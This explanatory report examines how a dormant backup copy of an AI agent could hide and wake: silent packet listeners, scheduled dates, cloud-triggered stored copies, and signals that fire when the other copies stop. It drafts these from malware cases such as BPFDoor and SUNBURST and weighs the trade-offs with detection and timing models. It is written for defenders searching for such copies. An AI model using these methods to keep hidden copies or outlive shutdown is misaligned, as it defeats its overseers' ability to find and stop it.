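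SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, is the best-documented victim. Intruders got in on 6 August 2021 and that December installed BPFDoor on servers that authenticate voice calls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government*, which reports the results of a joint government and private investigation. On 18 April 2025 they stole 9.82 GB of SIM data covering every subscriber. The company's monitoring picked up unusual activity late the next evening, according to CyberInsider's *SK Telecom says malware incident leaked customer USIM data*. By then, BPFDoor had been on the core servers for more than three years.

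When an SK Telecom server restarted abnormally in February 2022, the company checked only one of its six logs. The other five could have revealed BPFDoor, a vice minister says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025). There are also no logs for two and a half years of the intrusion, so nobody can rule out earlier leaks then.

A rival carrier, KT, found infected servers in March 2024 and dealt with them without telling the authorities. South Korea's privacy regulator later examined 38 infected servers that processed personal data (PIPC, 2026). The malware on them included BPFDoor, but the regulator could not determine what had happened because the network logs were missing. KT had deleted the logs of ten servers in April 2025, during the investigation of SK Telecom.

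#### J-magic

The other well-studied listener ran on office routers made by Juniper. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen began with a file somebody uploaded to VirusTotal in September 2023. Lumen's *The J-magic show* identifies the file as a variant of cd00r, an open-source program published in 2000 to explore the idea of an invisible backdoor. The variant checks incoming packets for any of five patterns and, when it finds one, connects to an address given in the packet.

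Some of the patterns also appear in flow records. Lumen searched its own records from mid-March to the start of September 2024 and kept only matches where the destination was a Juniper router. That left 36 addresses in several countries. A maker of electric panels in Norway had received seven matching packets in under three months, but many of the others had received only one, and Lumen considers those more likely to be false alarms. A matching packet suggests that somebody may have tried to wake something on the router, but it doesn't prove that the router was infected. The campaign had been active since mid-2023, at least nine months before the earliest records Lumen searched.

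Lumen could run this search because it had a sample of the malware and handles traffic for many networks. An office with neither would have seen one odd packet among millions.

J-magic also tests whoever wakes it. It encrypts five random characters with a public key and accepts commands only if the other side sends the characters back decrypted, which requires the matching private key. Lumen suspects the developer wanted to stop rival hackers from taking over the routers. The test would also stop defenders from sending commands, whereas PlugX accepted them from whoever held its server's address. But the router connects back before the test, so a defender who knew a wake-up pattern could in principle send it and see which machines respond.

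This record includes only listeners that have been found, so the three years at SK Telecom may be long or short for a program of this kind. None of these programs sent traffic while waiting that gave it away.

#### Getting the packet through

A silent listener needs administrator rights because an ordinary program isn't allowed to read other programs' packets. The wake-up packet must also reach the listener, which is difficult on most office computers. A router that uses address translation discards an unexpected packet from outside because its table has no entry for it. Company firewalls block most of the rest. A firewall on the infected Linux machine is less effective because the kernel copies the packet to the listener before the firewall decides what to block.

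Servers and devices at the edge of a network are easier to reach because they have to accept traffic from unknown sources. A company can't block incoming mail to its own mail gateway, for example. *Linux Backdoors Target Telecoms, Masquerade as Email Traffic* (Mascellino, 2026) reports new BPFDoor variants that hide in mail traffic and target such devices in South Korea and Taiwan.

An attacker may need only one infected machine inside a network to wake others that are harder to reach from outside. Rapid7 found that BPFDoor's controller, the program that sends the magic packets, can also run inside the victim's network and wake other infected machines from there. Traffic between two internal machines never crosses the company's outer firewall, and RITA normally discards it.

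Restarting or reinstalling a machine can remove a waiting agent. J-magic exists only in memory, so it disappears when the router restarts, though such routers rarely restart. If the machine's address changes, the operator no longer knows where to send the packet that wakes the agent.

A router has room for a listener but not for an AI model of tens of gigabytes, so the agent itself would have to run elsewhere. The listener would have to pass the signal on or start calling a model provider, and either would produce connections that a router doesn't normally make.

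### A date or a file on the same machine

SLEEPWALKER, a Windows program reported in August 2026, listens silently for commands and can also be triggered without a network. PolySwarm's *SLEEPWALKER passive backdoor awakens only when attackers call* lists 23 instructions the program accepts, including ones to run tasks on a schedule and load encrypted tasks from a local file. It is disguised as part of ESET's antivirus software and has no harmful functions of its own until it receives a task, so a file scanner has little to recognise. According to TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it*, there are no confirmed active campaigns using it.

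A fixed date is the simplest local trigger, and malware has used it for decades. The Shamoon program, which destroyed data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012, had its starting time written into it. A dormant agent could set its starting time with an entry in the operating system's scheduler, such as cron on Linux or Task Scheduler on Windows, so that none of its own code would be running while it waits. It could instead keep a small program running to check the clock, which would appear in the list of processes but not in the scheduler.

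An agent can also wake when a file appears, changes or is missing. If the file comes from outside, another program brings it in over the network, for example when a shared folder synchronises. The agent makes no connection of its own. It may poll for the file once a minute, but only software on the computer can record those checks.

Local triggers fail for ordinary reasons. The computer may be off at the scheduled time, and some schedulers skip missed jobs instead of running them later. Reinstalling the system or replacing the disk removes both the job and the agent. A fixed start date also doesn't change with events, so a backup set to start on 1 March will start then even if the working copies are still running, and won't start sooner if defenders destroy them all in January.

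When the scheduler wakes an agent, it normally logs that it started a program. After that, an agent woken by a local trigger looks like an agent woken any other way, because it has to load its model or call one.

### A stored copy that something else starts

A stored copy of an agent may be a folder on a disk, a saved image of a whole computer or a collection of files in a cloud account. Its own machine has no scheduled job to start it, but a person can start it by hand, and so can another AI agent that has the login.

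Cloud companies also sell services that run a program when an email arrives, at a set time, or when somebody sends a request to a particular web address (a webhook). The customer writes the rule, and the provider's systems wait for the trigger. The customer's computers don't run anything that watches for it, and the trigger never crosses the network of the company that is looking for the agent.

Before the agent wakes, the account contains its files and the rule, and somebody pays for the storage. Storage typically costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, so a 65 GB model costs around $1.30 a month and a 964 GB model around $19. The owner of a small hijacked account might notice the larger charge, but a company that spends thousands on storage probably wouldn't notice either.

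Waking an agent leaves much better evidence than dormancy does. The provider's activity log typically records which identity started a machine and when. An agent with its own large model also has to rent GPUs, which are expensive enough to attract attention. Renting them is also a likely point of failure, because new cloud accounts often have a GPU limit of zero until the provider approves a higher one. A backup in a small account that had never rented a GPU might wake up without one to run on.

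Long waits create other problems for a stored copy. Payment cards expire, and administrators change passwords and close unused accounts. Google deletes personal accounts after two years without activity, and the software platform GitHub switches off scheduled jobs in a public project after 60 days without changes. If the copy relies on a model provider, its access key may no longer work or the provider may have retired the model.

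Live agents can't reliably start a backup that should wake only after they are gone. They could instead keep postponing a scheduled start, which would go ahead once none of them was left to postpone it. The cloud account's activity log may record each postponement as a change to the schedule, and defenders could then search that log, instead of network traffic, for regular intervals. Defenders who find such a schedule should disable it before they shut down the agents postponing it.

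### Checking the machine instead of its traffic

A system can be infected without producing outgoing traffic or alerts, as Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 points out in Help Net Security's *What the BPFDoor backdoor tells us about attacks on the network edge* (2026). Defenders therefore have to look for inert copies by inspecting computers, accounts and storage directly, and no single check covers every agent design.

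| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open ports and long sessions | Held-open connections and ordinary listening programs | Silent listeners and stored copies |
| Packet filters | Silent listeners such as BPFDoor | Devices that the owner can't inspect |
| Scheduled jobs, mail rules and web hooks | Date triggers and copies that a cloud service starts | Programs that check the clock themselves; copies that a person starts |
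| Large files in storage | Model weights and saved machine images | Agents that use a provider or download a model later |
| New GPU use or first calls to a model provider | Most agents once they wake | Agents on machines that already do AI work |

#### Listeners and packet filters

Linux keeps a list of programs that receive raw packets, separate from its list of open ports. Network monitors and the program that obtains the machine's address have a good reason to be on it, but few others do, so on most servers the list is short enough for a person to read. IMDA advises companies to watch for unusual packet filters and for programs that start reading raw packets.

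An analyst can't clear a program just because its name on the list is familiar. Rapid7 found BPFDoor samples disguised as a hardware monitor for HPE servers and as Docker, a common tool for running software in isolated packages. The analyst also has to check the file behind the name and whether the real product is installed.

Scanning for known malware is quicker, but it can miss new variants. Rapid7 released a free script that looks for BPFDoor, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers release tool to detect stealthy BPFDoor implants in critical infrastructure networks* (2026). Two weeks later, Rapid7's *Stealthy BPFDoor Variants are a Needle That Looks Like Hay* (2026) described seven variants that were new to researchers and attributed the changes to defenders' wide use of the old signatures.

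Rapid7's researchers had looked for new variants by comparing the code of samples they had collected. They cut each program into blocks and measured the overlap between two programs, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = blocks in both programs / blocks in either program.

If two programs have 80 blocks each and share 60, they have 100 different blocks between them, and their similarity is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. Similar samples form clusters, and the researchers examined the samples outside the clusters. This and a comparison of the samples' features led them to a variant with an unfamiliar filter and new magic packets. The method needs a collection of samples to start from, and nobody has one for dormant agents' watchers.

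The owners of many edge devices can't run any of these checks. Beek describes the devices as closed boxes that typically can't run security software, and some support contracts restrict what customers may install. An infected machine's own tools may also produce false results. Symbiote, another Linux program, can hide its traffic from packet recorders on the same machine. A recording from a separate device on the network is more trustworthy, although it will show no sign of a dormant agent until the magic packet arrives.

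#### How much work a full search takes

Investigators inspected all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers in six rounds over nearly two months. They found malware on 28, or about one in 1,500, including five found after the interim report in May had put the total at 23. A similar inspection of 33,000 servers at KT found 94 infected, according to *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident*.

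These numbers favour the defender more than those for network traffic do. If a check at SK Telecom found every infected server and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, it would raise about 43 false alarms alongside 28 true ones, so roughly four alarms in ten would be correct. With one hostile pair among 2 million, the same false-alarm rate made only one alarm in 2,001 correct. A company has far fewer servers than source-destination pairs, and it can finish checking them. However, SK Telecom already knew it had intruders, and a company with one infected server or none would get mostly false alarms.

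#### Jobs, rules and web hooks

Scheduled jobs and cloud rules are easier to review than packets because each one is a written instruction. A useful review covers who created it, when it last ran, what it may start and whether its owner still works for the organization. A rule that has never run but has permission to rent GPUs is worth asking about.

Legitimate backups look very similar to an agent's failover. Many companies keep a stored copy of an important system that starts automatically when the main one fails, and the rule that starts it may also sit unused for years. The configuration doesn't distinguish the two, so the company has to keep a record of its own backups to make an entry without an owner stand out.

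#### Searching for the model

A storage inventory can list every file above, say, 3 GB without opening any of them. Some model formats are easy to confirm, such as the popular GGUF format, whose files begin with those four letters. Encryption hides the letters but not the size, and an encrypted 60 GB file that nobody can explain is still worth investigating.

The search works best where models are rare. A company that develops AI may have hundreds of copies of the same public model, and a dormant agent could use one of them without adding another. An agent that uses a provider's model needs no weights on the machine. Its files are small and hard to spot among other software projects, but a text search like the one that found CLOSEDQUORUM could pick them out if they are not encrypted.

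#### Watching for the start

An agent has to use a model once it wakes, whatever woke it. If it has its own model on disk, tens of gigabytes move into memory and an idle GPU becomes busy. If it has to download the weights first, 65 GB takes about nine minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and 964 GB takes more than two hours. A defender who sets an alert for either kind of activity might catch the agent before it does anything.

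An agent that uses an AI provider makes its first call within seconds of waking. A single lookup of the provider's domain in the DNS log is unusual enough to investigate on a server that has never contacted an AI company, though it would mean nothing on a programmer's laptop. The provider may have a better clue, such as an access key that becomes busy after eight months without a request.

But each provider may see only a fragment of the activity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange where model providers and cloud platforms would pool warning signs, because attackers already spread their requests over several models and companies. They also want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry an identifier that others can verify cryptographically. A backup that wakes after a year in storage might have an expired identifier or none. A power company that required a valid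 identifier could refuse the connection, and it would have a record of the attempt even if nobody had noticed the agent while it was dormant.

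## Choosing between polling and waiting to be woken

Polling produces check-ins that a defender can find, while an inert design needs an event or a date to start the agent. A developer, a hostile operator or the agent itself might choose between them. A given design produces the same traffic whoever chose it, but an operator can wake the agent by sending a packet to a silent listener or starting a stored copy by hand. If defenders have destroyed an agent's working copies, there may be nobody left to wake its backup.

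| Design | Wake delay | What can prevent waking | Dependence on others | Reach behind firewalls | Traces while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | Half the interval on average | A blocked address or suspended account | The service that holds the trigger | Good if outgoing connections are allowed | Repeated check-ins |
| Held-open connection | Seconds | A broken connection | The server at the other end | Good if outgoing connections are allowed | A long session with small, regular packets |
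| Silent listener | Seconds | A restart or a new network address | Somebody who knows the address and sends the packet | Poor from outside, better from inside | A packet filter on the machine |
| Fixed date | None, but the date may be wrong | A machine that is off or reinstalled | Nobody | Unaffected | A scheduled job or a running program |
| Copy in a cloud account | Usually seconds or minutes | A closed account or expired key | The cloud company and whatever sends the trigger | Outside the firewall | Stored files and a rule in the account |

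Polling also lets an operator see which copies still exist, an advantage the table leaves out. An inert copy may disappear when somebody replaces a disk, and its operator won't find out until the copy fails to start. Testing it beforehand would create the traffic that the design avoids.

### The chance of noticing a check-in

Suppose a defender has the same small chance, p, of noticing each check-in, independently of all the others. An agent that is dormant for a time D and polls at interval τ makes D/τ check-ins. The chance of missing them all is (1 − p)^(D/τ), so the chance of noticing at least one is

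1 − (1 − p)^(D/τ).

If p, the chance that the defender notices any one poll, is 0.0001, the defender has about a 58% chance of noticing an hourly poller within a year and a 3.6% chance of noticing a daily one. The daily poller would have to run for about 19 years before the chance of noticing it reached 50%. This value of p is invented, since nobody has measured it for a dormant agent.

Each extra copy increases the risk of detection for all of them. Twenty copies that poll the same address daily make 7,300 check-ins a year, which gives a 52% chance that a defender notices at least one. The defender can then search the logs for that address and find the others.

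#### Evidence that accumulates

Real check-ins aren't independent. The first one gives almost no evidence to a detector that looks for a repeating period, but about 20 punctual ones can be enough for detection if the pair has no other traffic. The formula with p = 0.0001 gives a 0.2% chance of detection after 20 check-ins, which badly underestimates the chance when a defender keeps long records and searches them for periods.

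An observer can eventually detect polling at a fixed interval just by counting packets. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) considers an observer who knows the statistics of normal traffic and is trying to tell whether someone is adding packets. When normal packets arrive at random, the number that can be added without detection grows only with the square root of the observation time. The observer will very probably detect a sender whose total grows faster than that. Fixed-interval polling adds packets in proportion to time, so it eventually exceeds the limit.

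Suppose a computer normally makes 1,000 connections a day at random moments. Over 30 days the total typically varies by about 173, and hourly polling adds 720. Daily polling adds only 30, and would take about 25 years to add three times the typical variation over the same period. This calculation requires knowing the exact average rate of normal traffic, which no office does, because a new project or a software update can change the rate by far more than one connection a day. Counting is also much weaker than a period search at detecting slow check-ins, because it ignores their regular timing.

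#### One exception that hides everything

If a company has put a program or destination on its detector's allow-list, the detector ignores every check-in from that program or to that destination, however many there are.

Suppose 99 networks in 100 have an exception that hides the agent's check-ins, and the remaining one detects 1% of them. The average p across all the networks is still 0.0001, but the chance of detecting an hourly poller within a year on a randomly chosen network falls from 58% to about 1%. The chance for a daily poller is also about 1%. The polling interval hardly matters in this case, and a defender would gain far more by reviewing exceptions than by improving the statistics.

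### What polling costs a waiting copy

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the decision to use a means of attack now or save it for later. Using the means, such as an exploit for an unknown software flaw, may reveal it to the target. The paper doesn't discuss AI agents, but a dormant copy of one is in a similar position because defenders may find it once it starts.

They define two probabilities, here measured over a year:

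- **Stealth (S)** is the chance that the resource will still be usable next year if its owner uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the chance that it will still be usable next year if its owner doesn't use it now.

The stakes vary from year to year. The owner knows the current stakes and how likely different stakes are in future, and uses the resource only when they reach a threshold T. Let q be the chance of that happening in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w a discount for gains that come a year later. The value of the resource is then

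V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV,

which gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with the roll of a die, so stakes from 1 to 6 are equally likely. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year. At a Persistence of 0.1, the best policy is to use the resource whatever the stakes. At 0.9, the owner should wait for stakes of 3 or higher, and at 1.0, for 4 or higher. Higher Stealth lowers this threshold, because an owner who can use the resource again has less reason to save it.

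Polling lowers Persistence because defenders can find the copy before anyone uses it. Suppose an inert copy has a Persistence of 0.9. Multiplying this by the chance that nobody notices a year of check-ins gives 0.87 for daily polling and 0.37 for hourly polling, again with p = 0.0001. The next table applies the formula to these figures. Its last column replaces the stakes of 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which Axelrod and Iliev use to represent rare but very important events.

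| Design | Persistence | Value, stakes 1 to 6 | Value, stakes 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert copy that somebody wakes at the best time | 0.90 | 6.5 | 24.6 |
| Daily polling | 0.87 | 6.3 | 22.9 |
| Fixed date, whatever the stakes | 0.90 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Hourly polling | 0.37 | 4.2 | 12.9 |

The model assumes that the owner learns the current stakes without risk or expense. A polling agent must check in to learn them, while a copy with a fixed date acts without knowing them. Here, knowing the stakes justifies daily polling but not hourly polling. With stakes of 1 to 6, polling loses its advantage over a fixed date once defenders have about a 9% chance of finding the copy each year, and with the more uneven stakes, once they have about a 22% chance. Defenders can therefore remove the benefit of polling without finding most of the copies.

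Searching for dormant copies could also have the unwelcome effect of prompting their operator to start them early, at lower stakes. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people look for software flaws, Persistence falls and attackers use the flaws they already have sooner. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who learned that defenders were looking for dormant agents.

The evidence for the model is thin. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to four cases, and estimate Stealth and Persistence from what they know of each one. Stuxnet relied on four unknown flaws that somebody might have fixed at any time, and its designers had hidden it carefully. The model predicts early use under those conditions, and the attackers apparently did use Stuxnet early. In the fourth case, China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, the model favored waiting. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had acted too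 soon, and did not treat the failed prediction as evidence against the model. The model is more useful for setting out the trade-off than for forecasting what an attacker will do.

### Noticing that a signal has stopped

A backup meant to wake when the other copies are gone has to detect that they are gone. One of those copies might send a last message, but a sudden shutdown could prevent that. The reliable alternative is a signal that repeats while the copies are working, so a missed signal shows that something has happened to them.

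Something has to keep checking for that signal. If the backup polls for it, the backup produces check-ins. If the working copies send the signal to a silent listener, the backup sends nothing, but the incoming packets still appear in flow records. If a cloud service waits for the signal and starts the backup when it stops, the regular traffic runs between the working copies and the service. An inert design can therefore move the repeated traffic elsewhere but not eliminate it. A defender who finds a working copy should examine its regular outgoing messages before shutting it down, since one of them may lead to the backup.

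A temporary network problem can look like the loss of the other copies. If such problems cause one hourly check in 1,000 to fail, a backup that starts after a single failure would start by mistake about nine times a year. Waiting for several failures in a row would reduce the mistakes, but the backup would take longer to start when the other copies really were lost.

The argument doesn't apply when the working copy and its backup are on the same computer, because the backup can check a local file or process without using the network. However, a defender who wipes the computer removes both copies.

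#### The copy with a date

A dormant copy can also start on a fixed date, which requires no signal and no monitoring of the other copies. But it can't tell whether it is needed, so it may start while the others are still running. If defenders destroy the others during a one-year wait, and are equally likely to do so at any time, the backup will start an average of six months after it is needed.

The copy could start on its scheduled date, check once whether the others are still running, and go back to sleep if they are. That would be polling with a very long interval.

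A fixed date works for an agent that is supposed to act on that date whatever has happened to the other copies. Such an agent doesn't need a signal, so the argument about absence applies to backups but not to all dormant agents.

### What happened with SUNBURST

Russia's foreign intelligence service hid SUNBURST, a piece of conventional malware, in updates to SolarWinds' network-management program Orion. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then made a DNS lookup for a name that contained an encoded label for the victim. The reply could shut the malware down or direct it to a control server, so the attackers could choose which victims to pursue.

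The security company FireEye was one of those victims. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes how the company found the intrusion. In late November 2020, it received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, and Mandia later called this one "severity-zero", according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. Staff followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone.

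FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took the Orion software apart and found the implant, SUNBURST. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reports that the attackers had by then been in the company's network for several months. FireEye specialises in detecting intrusions, yet it found SUNBURST through a login alert and code analysis, without recognising the implant's check-ins.

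Much earlier, in late May 2020, the US Justice Department had noticed a server running a trial version of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system, according to a WIRED report quoted by Schneier (2023) in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department called in Microsoft and Mandiant, then part of FireEye. SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw in their code and found none. The inquiry stalled in July, and a month later the department bought the software. If p is the chance that a check-in leads to the malware's discovery, it must account for the chance that investigators understand what they notice.

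SUNBURST also shows that the type of exception matters. The malware ran in a genuine Orion process, and its traffic to the control server imitated the protocol of SolarWinds' Orion Improvement Program. A detector that ignored all traffic from Orion would have missed every connection, but one that ignored only traffic to SolarWinds' own addresses would still have examined them, because the malware contacted a different domain.

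#### What the check-ins revealed afterwards

Once defenders knew the domain, they could use old check-ins to help judge how serious each intrusion was. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* sorted affected networks partly by their traffic. Organizations whose networks had contacted only the first domain, with no other sign of attacker activity, could rebuild their Orion servers and carry on. Those with traffic to a second control address had to assume a deeper intrusion.

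CISA put networks in the more serious group if their check-ins had suddenly stopped before 14 December without the defenders acting. The silence could mean that the attackers had moved to another channel. Like a backup waiting for a signal to stop, the defenders needed a record of the earlier traffic to learn anything from its absence.

GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), from the US government's audit office, reports that differences in how agencies preserved data limited the collection of evidence. CISA told organisations rebuilding their servers to keep logs for at least 180 days. When FireEye published its findings on 13 December 2020, 180 days of logs would have reached back only to mid-June, but SolarWinds had signed the infected updates between March and May.

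An inert implant would not have left this trail of lookups, and defenders would have had to examine each server to learn whether anyone had used it. They also couldn't have disabled it through its domain, as FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy did with SUNBURST. By 15 December the domain pointed to an address that triggered the program's shutdown feature. This did not remove attackers who had already set up other ways in.

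SUNBURST also needed a way out of the victim's network. CISA agreed in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections would have neutralised it. Some victims had such a firewall and saw no further exploitation, according to Security Magazine's *CISA believes SolarWinds attack could have been prevented with simple countermeasures*. CISA added that some agencies might be unable to block all outgoing connections and that doing so wouldn't stop every type of intrusion. A date trigger on the same server would still have woken the agent, though the agent might have been unable to reach anything outside the network.

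The same hackers also had a backup way into at least one network. *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (Zetter, 2023) reports that after investigators expelled them, they returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier and never used. Human operators outside the network could decide when they needed it. The backdoor may have polled during those three years even though it was unused, so the case doesn't show that an inert design survived where polling would have failed.

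### The cases nobody has found

Investigators can study only the malware they have discovered. The Record reports that Senator Mark Warner believed the SolarWinds intrusion would still be undetected if FireEye had not revealed it. CISA thought the attackers probably had other techniques that nobody had found. The backdoor in Zetter's account was discovered when the hackers used it, so similar backdoors that were never used may remain undiscovered.

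This bias affects any comparison of the two designs. Suppose attackers plant 100 polling programs and 100 inert ones, and defenders find 58 of the first group and 4 of the second. Polling programs would then make up 94% of the known cases, even though attackers used both designs equally often. Researchers can't tell from published cases how common each design is unless they also know how likely defenders are to find each one.

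It is just as hard to estimate how long malware stays hidden, as BPFDoor did for three years at SK Telecom. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for attacks that exploit unknown software flaws, but that average includes only attacks that were discovered.

Inspecting randomly chosen machines would give a less biased estimate, because the choice wouldn't depend on an alert. If inspectors examined n machines and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that the share with a dormant agent was below about 3/n. For 3,000 machines, that is one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that inspectors can reliably recognise a dormant agent, which nobody can yet guarantee.

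### Which design an AI model would choose

As of early December 2026, no known published experiment had tested whether AI models would choose polling or an inert design for a dormant copy. The OpenAI agents that sent one another heartbeats every one to three minutes in July are only weak evidence, because they were coordinating work in progress and had a reason to want quick answers. A backup waiting for months would not have that reason.

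A useful experiment would have to run on an isolated network and give the model a real choice between polling and waiting to be woken, since a model whose only tool fetches web pages can do little except poll. Researchers would also need to vary whether the model knew that somebody was watching the network, and repeat each test many times, because the same model may choose differently each time. Defenders could use the results to decide whether to focus more on traffic logs or on inspecting machines, but only for the models and conditions tested.
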